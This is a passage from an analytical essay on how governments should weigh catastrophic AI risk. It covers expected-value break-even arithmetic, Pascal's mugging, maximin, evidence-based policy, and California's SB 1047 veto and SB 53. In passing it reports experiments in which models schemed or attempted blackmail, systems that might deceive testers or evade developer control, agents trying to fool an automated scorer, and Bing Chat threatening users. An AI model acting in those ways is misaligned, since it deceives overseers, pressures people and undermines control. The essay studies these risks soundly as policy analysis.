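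For example, a programme to test and secure frontier models might cost $1 billion and cut the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1%. If the catastrophe were certain, the programme would save $100 billion, so it breaks even at a probability of 1%. People who disagree about whether the risk is 3% or 30% don't need to settle the question before deciding on the programme, because it is worthwhile in both cases. They would need to settle it if their estimates fell on either side of 1%, such as 0.1% and 3%.

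That calculation counts only money. US agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and the same programme breaks even if the probability of extinction is about 1 in 800,000. The superforecasters' median estimate is roughly 3,000 times that. Ng's estimate is about 12 times too low to justify the programme, but it would still justify spending up to $80 million on the same 1% reduction.

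The result doesn't depend on extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would put the break-even point at 1 in 80,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives such a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 1,250 by 2030 even if AI progresses slowly. The Breakthrough Journal essay, which criticizes extinction estimates, gives a good reason to focus on these smaller disasters. It cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. A government would still want to prevent that war, even though humanity would survive it.

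The weak point of the calculation is r. Forecasters have put far more work into estimating p, but as another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed, you can't work out from a probability of doom how much a particular law would reduce it. If the $1 billion programme removes 0.01% of the risk of extinction instead of 1%, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 8,000. If a measure makes catastrophe more likely, r is negative and no value of p can justify the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI development have this effect, so Hubinger could not win the argument by proving his 10% estimate.

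### Pascal's mugging

Going from trillions to quadrillions made the programme look like a bargain almost regardless of the evidence, which should make us suspicious. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

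Some people who worry about extinction count in L all the future generations that would never be born, which can make L arbitrarily large. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager on God's existence, because it makes preventing extinction everybody's top priority at any probability above zero.

Price accepts that this would be a reasonable objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but he thinks it has little relevance to AI because the probabilities that experts claim are far from tiny. The surveys do report such probabilities, but this won't persuade someone who thinks the surveys measure little more than mood. A mugger who says there is a 10% chance that he will keep his promise is no more credible than one who says one in a billion. AI differs from the mugger because there is independent evidence about how a catastrophe could happen, such as AISI's cyber tests and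 the July attack on Hugging Face. This evidence is much stronger for misuse and moderately large disasters than for extinction.

The valuation of lives is also less reliable at this scale. The $10 million figure comes largely from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. Multiplying it by the world's population gives about 700 years of the world's economic output, which nobody could pay. A very large L can also count against precaution. If there is a small chance that advanced AI would save humanity from a pandemic or an asteroid, delaying AI also puts eight billion lives at stake, and the result depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

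Expected value is a useful guide when the possible loss is large but bounded and the measure against it is cheap. For extinction, the result mostly reflects the assumptions used to calculate it.

### Planning for the worst case

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options without using probabilities. A person following it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, the rule leads to absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago, because the plane might crash on the way.

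The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is nevertheless a sound basis for precaution under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The threat is realistic.

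If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has reliable probabilities for extinction, AI meets one of the conditions for a much more cautious rule than expected value. Another condition is an unacceptable outcome, and hardly anyone would deny that extinction is one. Their objection therefore does not show that governments should wait.

How much people care about the gains they would forgo depends on the policy. If a company has to test a model for a month before releasing it, the public loses very little. If governments permanently stopped AI development, people might lose medicines and a great deal of wealth, and most would care about that. Gardiner's conditions therefore support safeguards such as a month of testing much more clearly than they support a ban.

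The requirement that the threat be realistic excludes cases like the mugger's. When Ng calls extinction by AI science fiction, he is in effect saying that it fails this requirement too. Overpopulation on Mars calls for no precaution because no option open to a government today leads to it, whether or not it is realistic. The models that companies are training now, however, might be early steps towards an AI catastrophe. Misuse through cyberattacks is clearly a realistic threat. Loss of control is harder to judge, because some of its premises now have evidence behind them, while the claim that people would fail to regain control is still conjecture. Gardiner's rule cannot settle that case until someone decides how much conjecture a realistic threat may contain, which is close to what the two sides already disagree about.

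### The victims of precaution

Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions create risks of their own. If regulators keep a drug off the market until they are certain it is safe, some patients will die without it. If a country gives up nuclear power for fear of accidents, it may burn more coal, which also kills. A principle that forbids any action that could cause serious harm would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein argued that people who find the principle helpful usually consider only some of the people who could be harmed.

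Delaying AI could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would allow doctors to prevent 1% of those deaths, and that a slowdown postpones this by a year. The slowdown would then lead to 600,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, it would prevent more deaths than it causes, on average, only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000.

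On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the slowdown would have to remove about 2% of the risk, which seems possible but is far from guaranteed. On Hubinger's estimate, it would have to remove less than 0.1%. On Ng's, the whole risk is much smaller than 1 in 13,000, so no slowdown could be worthwhile. The decision here therefore depends on the probability, and a government can't justify the slowdown by showing that it is worthwhile on everyone's estimate.

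Sunstein defended a narrower principle for the worst risks, including catastrophes that governments can't quantify. Under this principle, precaution is sensible as long as regulators also count what it costs and whom it harms. This is compatible with Gardiner's view, since both would approve a cheap safeguard against a credible disaster and hesitate over an expensive one.

### Learning before deciding

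Governments usually have options between a ban and doing nothing. They can often take a small step now and decide on a larger one later, when they know more.

Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $100 billion and would completely prevent a $10 trillion loss that has a 0.5% chance of happening. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the restriction isn't worth its cost. But suppose the government could first spend $1 billion on research that would show, early enough to act, whether the danger was real. It would then impose the restriction only in the 0.5% of cases where it was needed. The expected cost of this plan is $1.5 billion, including the research, compared with $50 billion for doing nothing.

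Real tests make mistakes, but even a mediocre one is well worth having. Suppose the research detects a real danger only half the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The government would then miss half of the real dangers, at an expected cost of $25 billion, and would spend about $5 billion, on average, on restrictions that follow false alarms. Adding the cost of the research and the justified restrictions brings the total to about $31 billion.

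The example works because the information arrives before the loss and the government acts on it. Research that reveals a danger too late to do anything about it is worthless, however accurate it is. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have a reason to favor restrictions over research, while those who expect it much later have a reason to favor research.

How easily a step can be undone matters for the same reason. A government can repeal a testing requirement that proves pointless, although an agency and the firms that profit from compliance may fight to keep it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. When new information is likely to come soon, it is worth giving up some benefit to avoid a step that can't be undone. But waiting can also cause permanent losses, as when a patient dies during the delay.

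### How sure a sceptic has to be

In a 2010 paper, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that when someone calculates a tiny risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong is often much larger than the risk itself. Their main example was the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. The overall risk is the chance that the argument behind the estimate is sound multiplied by the risk if it is, plus the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk in that case.

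Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possible flaw contributes 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, to the overall risk. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a million, so the overall risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the argument suggested.

This affects Ng's estimate more than most. If the risk would be 1% were he wrong, his chance of being wrong must be at most 1 in 100,000 for the overall figure to stay near one in 10 million. Few people are that reliable about anything, and Ng's own view of the field's future has changed several times since 2015. High estimates change by a much smaller factor. If there is an even chance that Hubinger's reasoning is worthless, and the risk would then be only 0.1%, his 10% falls to about 5%.

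This argument is limited, however, because nearly all of the one in 10,000 comes from the two figures of 1%, both of which are guesses. If we could always assume a 1% risk when an argument fails, anything would look dangerous, even a new toaster. We have plenty of other reasons to think that humanity is safe from the toaster even if the manufacturer's safety report is wrong, so the risk remains practically zero. A sceptic about AI risk would have to show that there are equally good reasons to think we are safe from AI if the sceptic's main argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point shows that a sceptic's estimate of one in 10 million needs extraordinary support, but not what the right estimate is.

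Price builds on the same thought with his slogan "big bang, low bar", which means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials were appalled at the suggestion, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards put it at about 1 in 100.

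Price admits that the AI case is less clear-cut. Thiokol's engineers were warning about a component they knew very well, while AI researchers are warning about machines that nobody has built. But far more than seven lives may be at stake. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Ng's estimate for extinction is the same number, though a risk per flight and a risk per century are not really comparable. So Ng could accept Price's standard and still claim that AI meets it. Price would then ask whether Ng had allowed for the possibility that his estimate was wrong.

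Price concludes that people who want to set the risk aside have a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to take it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions. Both can be right, because the two burdens apply to different decisions. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Investigating a possible catastrophe is like admitting a patient for tests. Forbidding a company to release a product is more like a conviction, although a mistaken prohibition is easier to correct than a mistaken prison sentence. Price makes a strong case for investigating AI risk, but justifying any particular law requires a further argument.

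Many experts seem to draw this distinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. Of these, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction by AI a probability well below 1%, but when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, they gave AI the largest share.

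Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research, and suggests that better explanations would change their minds. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, so the finding is only weak evidence that the sceptics are wrong.

### Precaution in international law

Some lawyers think governments are not free to choose among these rules. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, which would bind states even without a treaty on AI. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that, because extinction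 is irreversible, states may not cite scientific uncertainty about its probability as a reason to delay regulation.

Druzin and colleagues don't claim that extinction is likely. By their account, most of the experts who warn of it say that the risk is unclear and so cannot be discounted, and there is no scientific consensus. In that respect their argument is better protected against Narayanan and Kapoor's objection than Hubinger's 10% is, since it starts from the absence of a reliable number. (Druzin himself signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction.)

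The argument is weaker on the law. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers still dispute what exactly the precautionary principle requires. Its best-known formulation, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers environmental damage. Even in environmental law, international courts have been cautious. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but did not find that it already was. To apply the principle to AI, a court would have to accept it as binding, extend it beyond the environment, and decide that a threat that depends on machines nobody has built is serious enough to trigger it.

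A court that did all this would still have to decide what states must do. The Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective measures", so a measure's cost and its effect on the risk would matter in law, as they do in the break-even formula. One state might claim that it had met its obligation by paying for safety tests, while another might insist that the obligation requires a ban on superintelligence. People with diseases that AI might help to cure also have a right to life, so a government accused of doing too little could present Sunstein's objection as a human rights argument.

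## How much evidence a law should need

Restricting what companies may build takes much more justification than investigating a possible catastrophe, so a legislature has to decide how much evidence it wants before it passes a particular law. Since 2024 a varied group of academics, investors and politicians has called for evidence-based AI policy, the position that AI rules, especially costly ones, should rest on demonstrated risks rather than conjecture. Hardly anyone rejects this outright, but people disagree about what counts as evidence, who has it, and whether a legislature that lacks it should wait or pass a law to obtain it. California is a useful case because its governor vetoed one bill on catastrophic AI risk on 29 September 2024 and signed another exactly a year later.

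### The case for evidence first

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics published a statement titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

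They wanted the evidence for a rule to be stronger the bigger the commitment it involved, so a ban would need much better evidence than a reporting duty. They thought much more powerful and risky models were likely in the near future, and wanted an early-warning system that would test models in the laboratory for dangerous capabilities and collect reports of misuse after release. They also suggested that a registry of capable models might help.

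The break-even formula from the previous section supports this grading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A rule that forbids some releases costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by 20%, so it is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is at least 5%. A reporting rule cuts the risk by only 1%, but it costs $20 million, so it is worth its cost if the probability is at least 0.2%. A legislator who can't tell whether the probability is nearer 1% or 10% can pass the reporting rule now and postpone the decision on the other rule until more is known.

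Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks more likely could still agree in advance on what to do if it does.

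Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for a stricter rule in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks, which were still discussed largely as "research questions and hypotheticals". He added that existing law already covers every new computer system and that earlier alarms had proved false. For example, many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He had also seen no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election.

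Casado's rule would block a new reporting requirement just as firmly as a ban, although the academics whose approach he praised wanted more transparency. He also defines marginal risk differently from them, as "a new class of risk" that calls for a fundamental change in policy. On that definition, AI that made a familiar kind of attack ten times as common might add no marginal risk, because the kind of attack would not be new. The false alarms are a fair reason to be wary of the next warning, but GPT-2's harmlessness is poor evidence about models that can break into company networks, because GPT-2 struggled to keep to one subject for a page.

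### Why the evidence may not arrive

In February 2025, three computer scientists, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, replied to both texts in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but object that a legislature that sets a high standard of evidence for all regulation also blocks the rules that would produce the evidence.

AI companies hold much of what the public would need to know, and they choose what to publish. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users when it launched in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. Companies also have a legal reason not to record possible problems. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible fault may give evidence to an opposing lawyer. If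 a company has no record of a danger, its staff may simply have followed this advice.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly hateful statements, but subtler prejudices survive in how it describes different groups of people. A government that waits for measurements will deal with the first problem and neglect the second. Casper and colleagues add that the companies facing regulation produce a good deal of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

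They also cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded, as an example of a disaster without precedent. A good record can make people complacent, but Challenger is an awkward example of a disaster without prior evidence, because engineers had warned against the launch.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because governments come to understand the risks through these rules.

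Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. Nine simply require developers to document something, such as their risk assessments, their security measures, the computing power they use, or how they would shut a system down. Others would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report serious incidents, and let courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. By the paper's count, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute, by February 2025.

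The distinction is useful, but less clear than the food example suggests. A duty to publish a safety plan and follow it looks like a process rule, but it works as a ban if the plan promises that the company won't release a model above a certain level of danger. Casper and colleagues also dismiss the costs rather quickly, calling the downside of making developers register large models "practically negligible" without citing any measurement of it. Their claim is plausible for a company that has just spent $100 million on training, but less so for a start-up. A principle that requires evidence about risks should also require some evidence about costs.

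### What the tobacco industry's record can show

Casper and colleagues use three quotations to show how old the demand for more evidence is. The first is from a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. The second is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change. The third is from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

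Casper and colleagues take the history from *Merchants of Doubt*, by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. When governments considered acting on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, the industries concerned promoted biased science and told the public there was not yet enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run such a campaign. After leaving and changing his mind, he called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

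The resemblance between the quotations is weak evidence about AI, because an honest opponent of a baseless rule would use much the same words. Blanking out the subject of the congressional quotation also removes relevant context. Lofgren made nearly the same point in her own letter to the bill's author, where the precaution was a restriction on open-source models. She cited a federal report from the previous month that advised the government to monitor such models but not restrict them for the time being. Whether or not the report was right, she was relying on evidence.

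The science was also more settled. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so in 1965 the industry's defenders were disputing a finding. No comparable finding exists for AI catastrophe, so the precedent can't show that governments should act on every danger an industry calls unproven. It is much better evidence for requiring disclosure, even if AI turns out to be safe, because tobacco companies knew things about their product that they kept from the public.

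Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 statement had company ties that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or software firms. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not say which. A legislator reading the statement would have wanted to know about these ties, though an undisclosed interest doesn't make an argument wrong.

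The two camps have since moved closer together. In July 2025 all seventeen academics and three new co-authors published a successor to the statement, this time with a list of company ties. They acknowledged that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels had used the language of evidence to justify inaction. They wrote that policymakers who lack evidence should still act, because policy can speed up its production. They recommended testing before release, more disclosure to the public as well as to governments, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith. Most of this is process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense. They also noted that health policy generally relies on trials and observational data, whereas economic policy also accepts theoretical forecasts. Nobody can run a trial of an AI catastrophe, so a legislature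 that holds AI policy to the health policy standard would in effect never act in advance.

### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by nearly 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes the legislature's problem as an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on limited evidence, might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". Waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, and if capabilities leapt suddenly, it might be too late to reduce the risk at all. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this passage in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators.

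The dilemma mostly concerns risks such as large-scale attacks by malicious people and loss of control. The Assembly committee says scientists are still debating the extent of these dangers. Deepfakes and biased algorithms hardly raise the dilemma because they have already done harm.

Anyone who waited from January 2025 to the end of 2026 would have learned a good deal about cyberattacks and rogue agents, much less about biological weapons, and almost nothing about whether people could regain control of a far more capable system. Much of this evidence exists because someone had arranged in advance to collect it, as the British government did by setting up AISI. Some of it came to light by luck, since Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

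This supports Casper and colleagues' view that governments should not expect evidence to accumulate while they wait. A rule that generates evidence is also the natural response to the dilemma, if the evidence comes before the disaster.

### SB 1047 and the label "science fiction"

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, and the state Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9 (Fortune, 2024).

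Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, secure the model against theft, and keep the ability to shut it down completely. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the rules.

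ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* lists the harms that SB 1047 defined as critical. They included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model commits on its own, if these caused at least $500 million in damage. An earlier draft counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Wiener's bill thus contained a test of marginal risk months before the seventeen academics recommended one. That draft was also stricter in one respect, since developers could formally find a model safe only if they could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability.

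KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reports that as the vote approached, prominent people in the AI industry, including many who had raised safety concerns themselves, dismissed the worries behind the bill as science fiction. Ng told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology" when it should have regulated the concrete risks of actual applications. He asked whether Californians wanted start-ups to spend their money on writing code or on lawyers and auditors. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said that it "almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this".

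Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a more careful case. In a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or new weapons. She also argued that the science of testing was too immature for the duties the bill imposed, because there were not yet standard evaluations to confirm whether a model could cause critical harm.

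Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He complained that opponents called the bill's supporters "doomers" obsessed with *Terminator*-style "science fiction" threats. Such threats "are not the focus of this legislation", he wrote, whatever one thought of them. The bill dealt with models that could help people create new pathogens or shut down the electricity grid or the banking system. He cited a biologist at MIT who expected AI to be able to create new pathogens soon, and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had named such weapons as a potential threat from their own models.

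Wiener was largely right about the text of the bill. Two of the main harms it covered were forms of misuse, and none required superintelligence or extinction. Only the passage about crimes that a model commits on its own was at all similar to the *Terminator*. People who dismissed the bill as science fiction were therefore criticizing a scenario that it did not depend on.

Lofgren wanted evidence that advanced models had already done such harm, and there was none. Wiener offered expert judgement that models would soon be able to do it. Both could be correct, but they disagreed over whether a law may rest on evidence about a capability before anyone has used it. Lofgren's argument about testing was stronger because it concerned the remedy, and a law can be badly designed even if the danger is certain. Wiener replied that a federal standards agency had already published draft guidance, and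 that a state that waited for completely clear standards would never legislate.

People who demand evidence for a law without saying how much would be enough can use that demand to reject any law they oppose. Lofgren considered discrimination by AI well documented and a better subject for law than catastrophic risk. But Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford center, dismissing rules on AI discrimination because there "hasn't been massive evidence" of a problem.

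### The veto

In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he said California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

These two demands are compatible, because a trajectory analysis studies where capabilities are heading, and a government can have one before any catastrophe. Newsom was therefore asking for less than Lofgren, whose standard required past harm. But he did not say what such an analysis would have to show, so nobody could know when his condition had been met.

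His specific objections were more about the bill's scope. He wrote that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting, and that it set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

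In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd", because some of the leading minds in AI had helped to write it. This argument relies on the standing of those experts, whereas Newsom had asked for data.

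### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom then commissioned an expert report on frontier models to advise the state on which measures it could already justify. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led it. Li had signed the September 2024 statement, which called for a high evidentiary standard, and Chayes and Cuéllar later co-wrote its successor. Rishi Bommasani, first author on both the statement and its successor, was also a lead author on the report.

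The group published its report in June 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the report advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk and to make companies disclose their risks and what they do about them. It recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It used the tobacco industry's history to argue that AI companies know the most about their models and should share their internal risk assessments. It also warned that sufficiently capable systems might deceive their testers, so oversight should extend to models that a company uses only internally.

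Wiener built his second bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

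- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

California law does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage, nor harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. Its threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 people, is very far from extinction, since a single airliner crash can kill that many.

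The table compares the main thresholds and duties in the two bills. The 72-hour deadline for SB 1047 comes from a summary by Inside Global Tech.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers | All above the threshold | All above the threshold, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
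| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Release of a risky model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Legal, with a published report |
| Ability to shut a model down | Mandatory | Optional |
| Outside audits | Mandatory | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
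| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the protection for whistleblowers and the plan for a public computing cluster, and dropped the Board of Frontier Models. It mainly requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law does not specify how safe a model must be. This answers Lofgren's objection about immature testing, since a company can describe its own tests and the state doesn't need a standard. A company that promises not to release dangerous models must keep that promise, but it can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty for violating the plan is at most 0.2% of a large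 developer's annual revenue.

### Why the second bill became law

Better evidence may explain the different outcomes. In the statute, the legislature refers to recent advances in capability that could pose catastrophic risks, and the committee's analysis cites new experiments in which models schemed or attempted blackmail. But the committee still described the evidence on rogue AI as small, though growing, and knew of no advanced model that had caused mass casualties. SB 53 would have failed Lofgren's test in 2025, as SB 1047 had in 2024. It also has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Newsom had objected to a threshold based on a model's size. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year in light of new evidence, but only the legislature can change them.

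Different wording explains even less of why the second bill passed and the first failed. If the first had failed because it was labelled "science fiction", the second would probably have used milder language. Instead, it replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and listed evading a developer's control among the dangers. Loss of control had the least evidence of any danger listed, yet legislators were evidently willing to include it in the statute.

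The wording did change what the law covers, partly in a way that went against the evidence. The definition's second item covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. It does not apply if a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid, although tests had provided better evidence for this sort of misuse than for loss of control.

The best explanation for why SB 53 became law after SB 1047 was vetoed is that it imposed lighter duties. It is weaker on nearly every point that would have cost developers money or restricted what they could do, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #63* called it the "weaker sequel". The outcome fits the graded version of evidence-based policy, in which stricter laws need stronger evidence, because the same uncertain evidence was enough to require disclosure but not to ban release.

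It also fits the less flattering explanation that industry fought SB 53 less hard because the bill required less of it. Anthropic supported SB 53, whereas in 2024 it had at first refused to support SB 1047 without amendments. The committee says that legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", and does not mention any new evidence for the cuts. They dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also kept companies' risk assessments of their internal models from the public, and limited several types of reportable incident to those that hurt someone. Someone who wanted the law to generate evidence would have had little reason to drop the audits or make those last two changes.

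The record doesn't show which account is right. The evidence, the duties in the bill and the politics all changed within the same year, so their effects can't be separated without knowing whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 in 2024 or vetoed SB 1047 again in 2025. His veto message gives his official reasons, but not how much weight he gave to lobbying, to the members of Congress who opposed the first bill, or to the lack of a federal law.

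It is also unclear how much evidence SB 53 will produce. By a rough count, it covers about half of Casper and colleagues' fifteen measures, wholly or in part. The Hugging Face attack shows a possible gap. Nobody died, so on the statute's wording OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it met the one definition that requires no physical injury or large-scale damage. It covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could argue that agents trying to fool an automated scorer did not meet this definition. SB 1047 would have counted a critical failure of technical controls as an incident if it increased the risk of critical harm, which fits the attack better.

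Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The law requires the office to combine the reports and remove the companies' names, so readers may not know whether several incidents came from one careless developer or from the whole industry.

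## Arguments from science fiction and from commercial motive

People who dismissed SB 1047 as science fiction were judging the fear behind the bill by its supposed source. Ng did the same with the warnings of September 2026 when he attributed them to a desire for publicity and for influence over regulation. A claim can be true even if it comes from storytellers or salesmen, so the technical case still has to be examined. These arguments appeal to people because they seem to make that unnecessary.

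### What "science fiction" can mean

Someone who calls catastrophic AI risk science fiction may mean that the idea began in fiction, that it is implausible, or that it relies on vivid detail instead of evidence.

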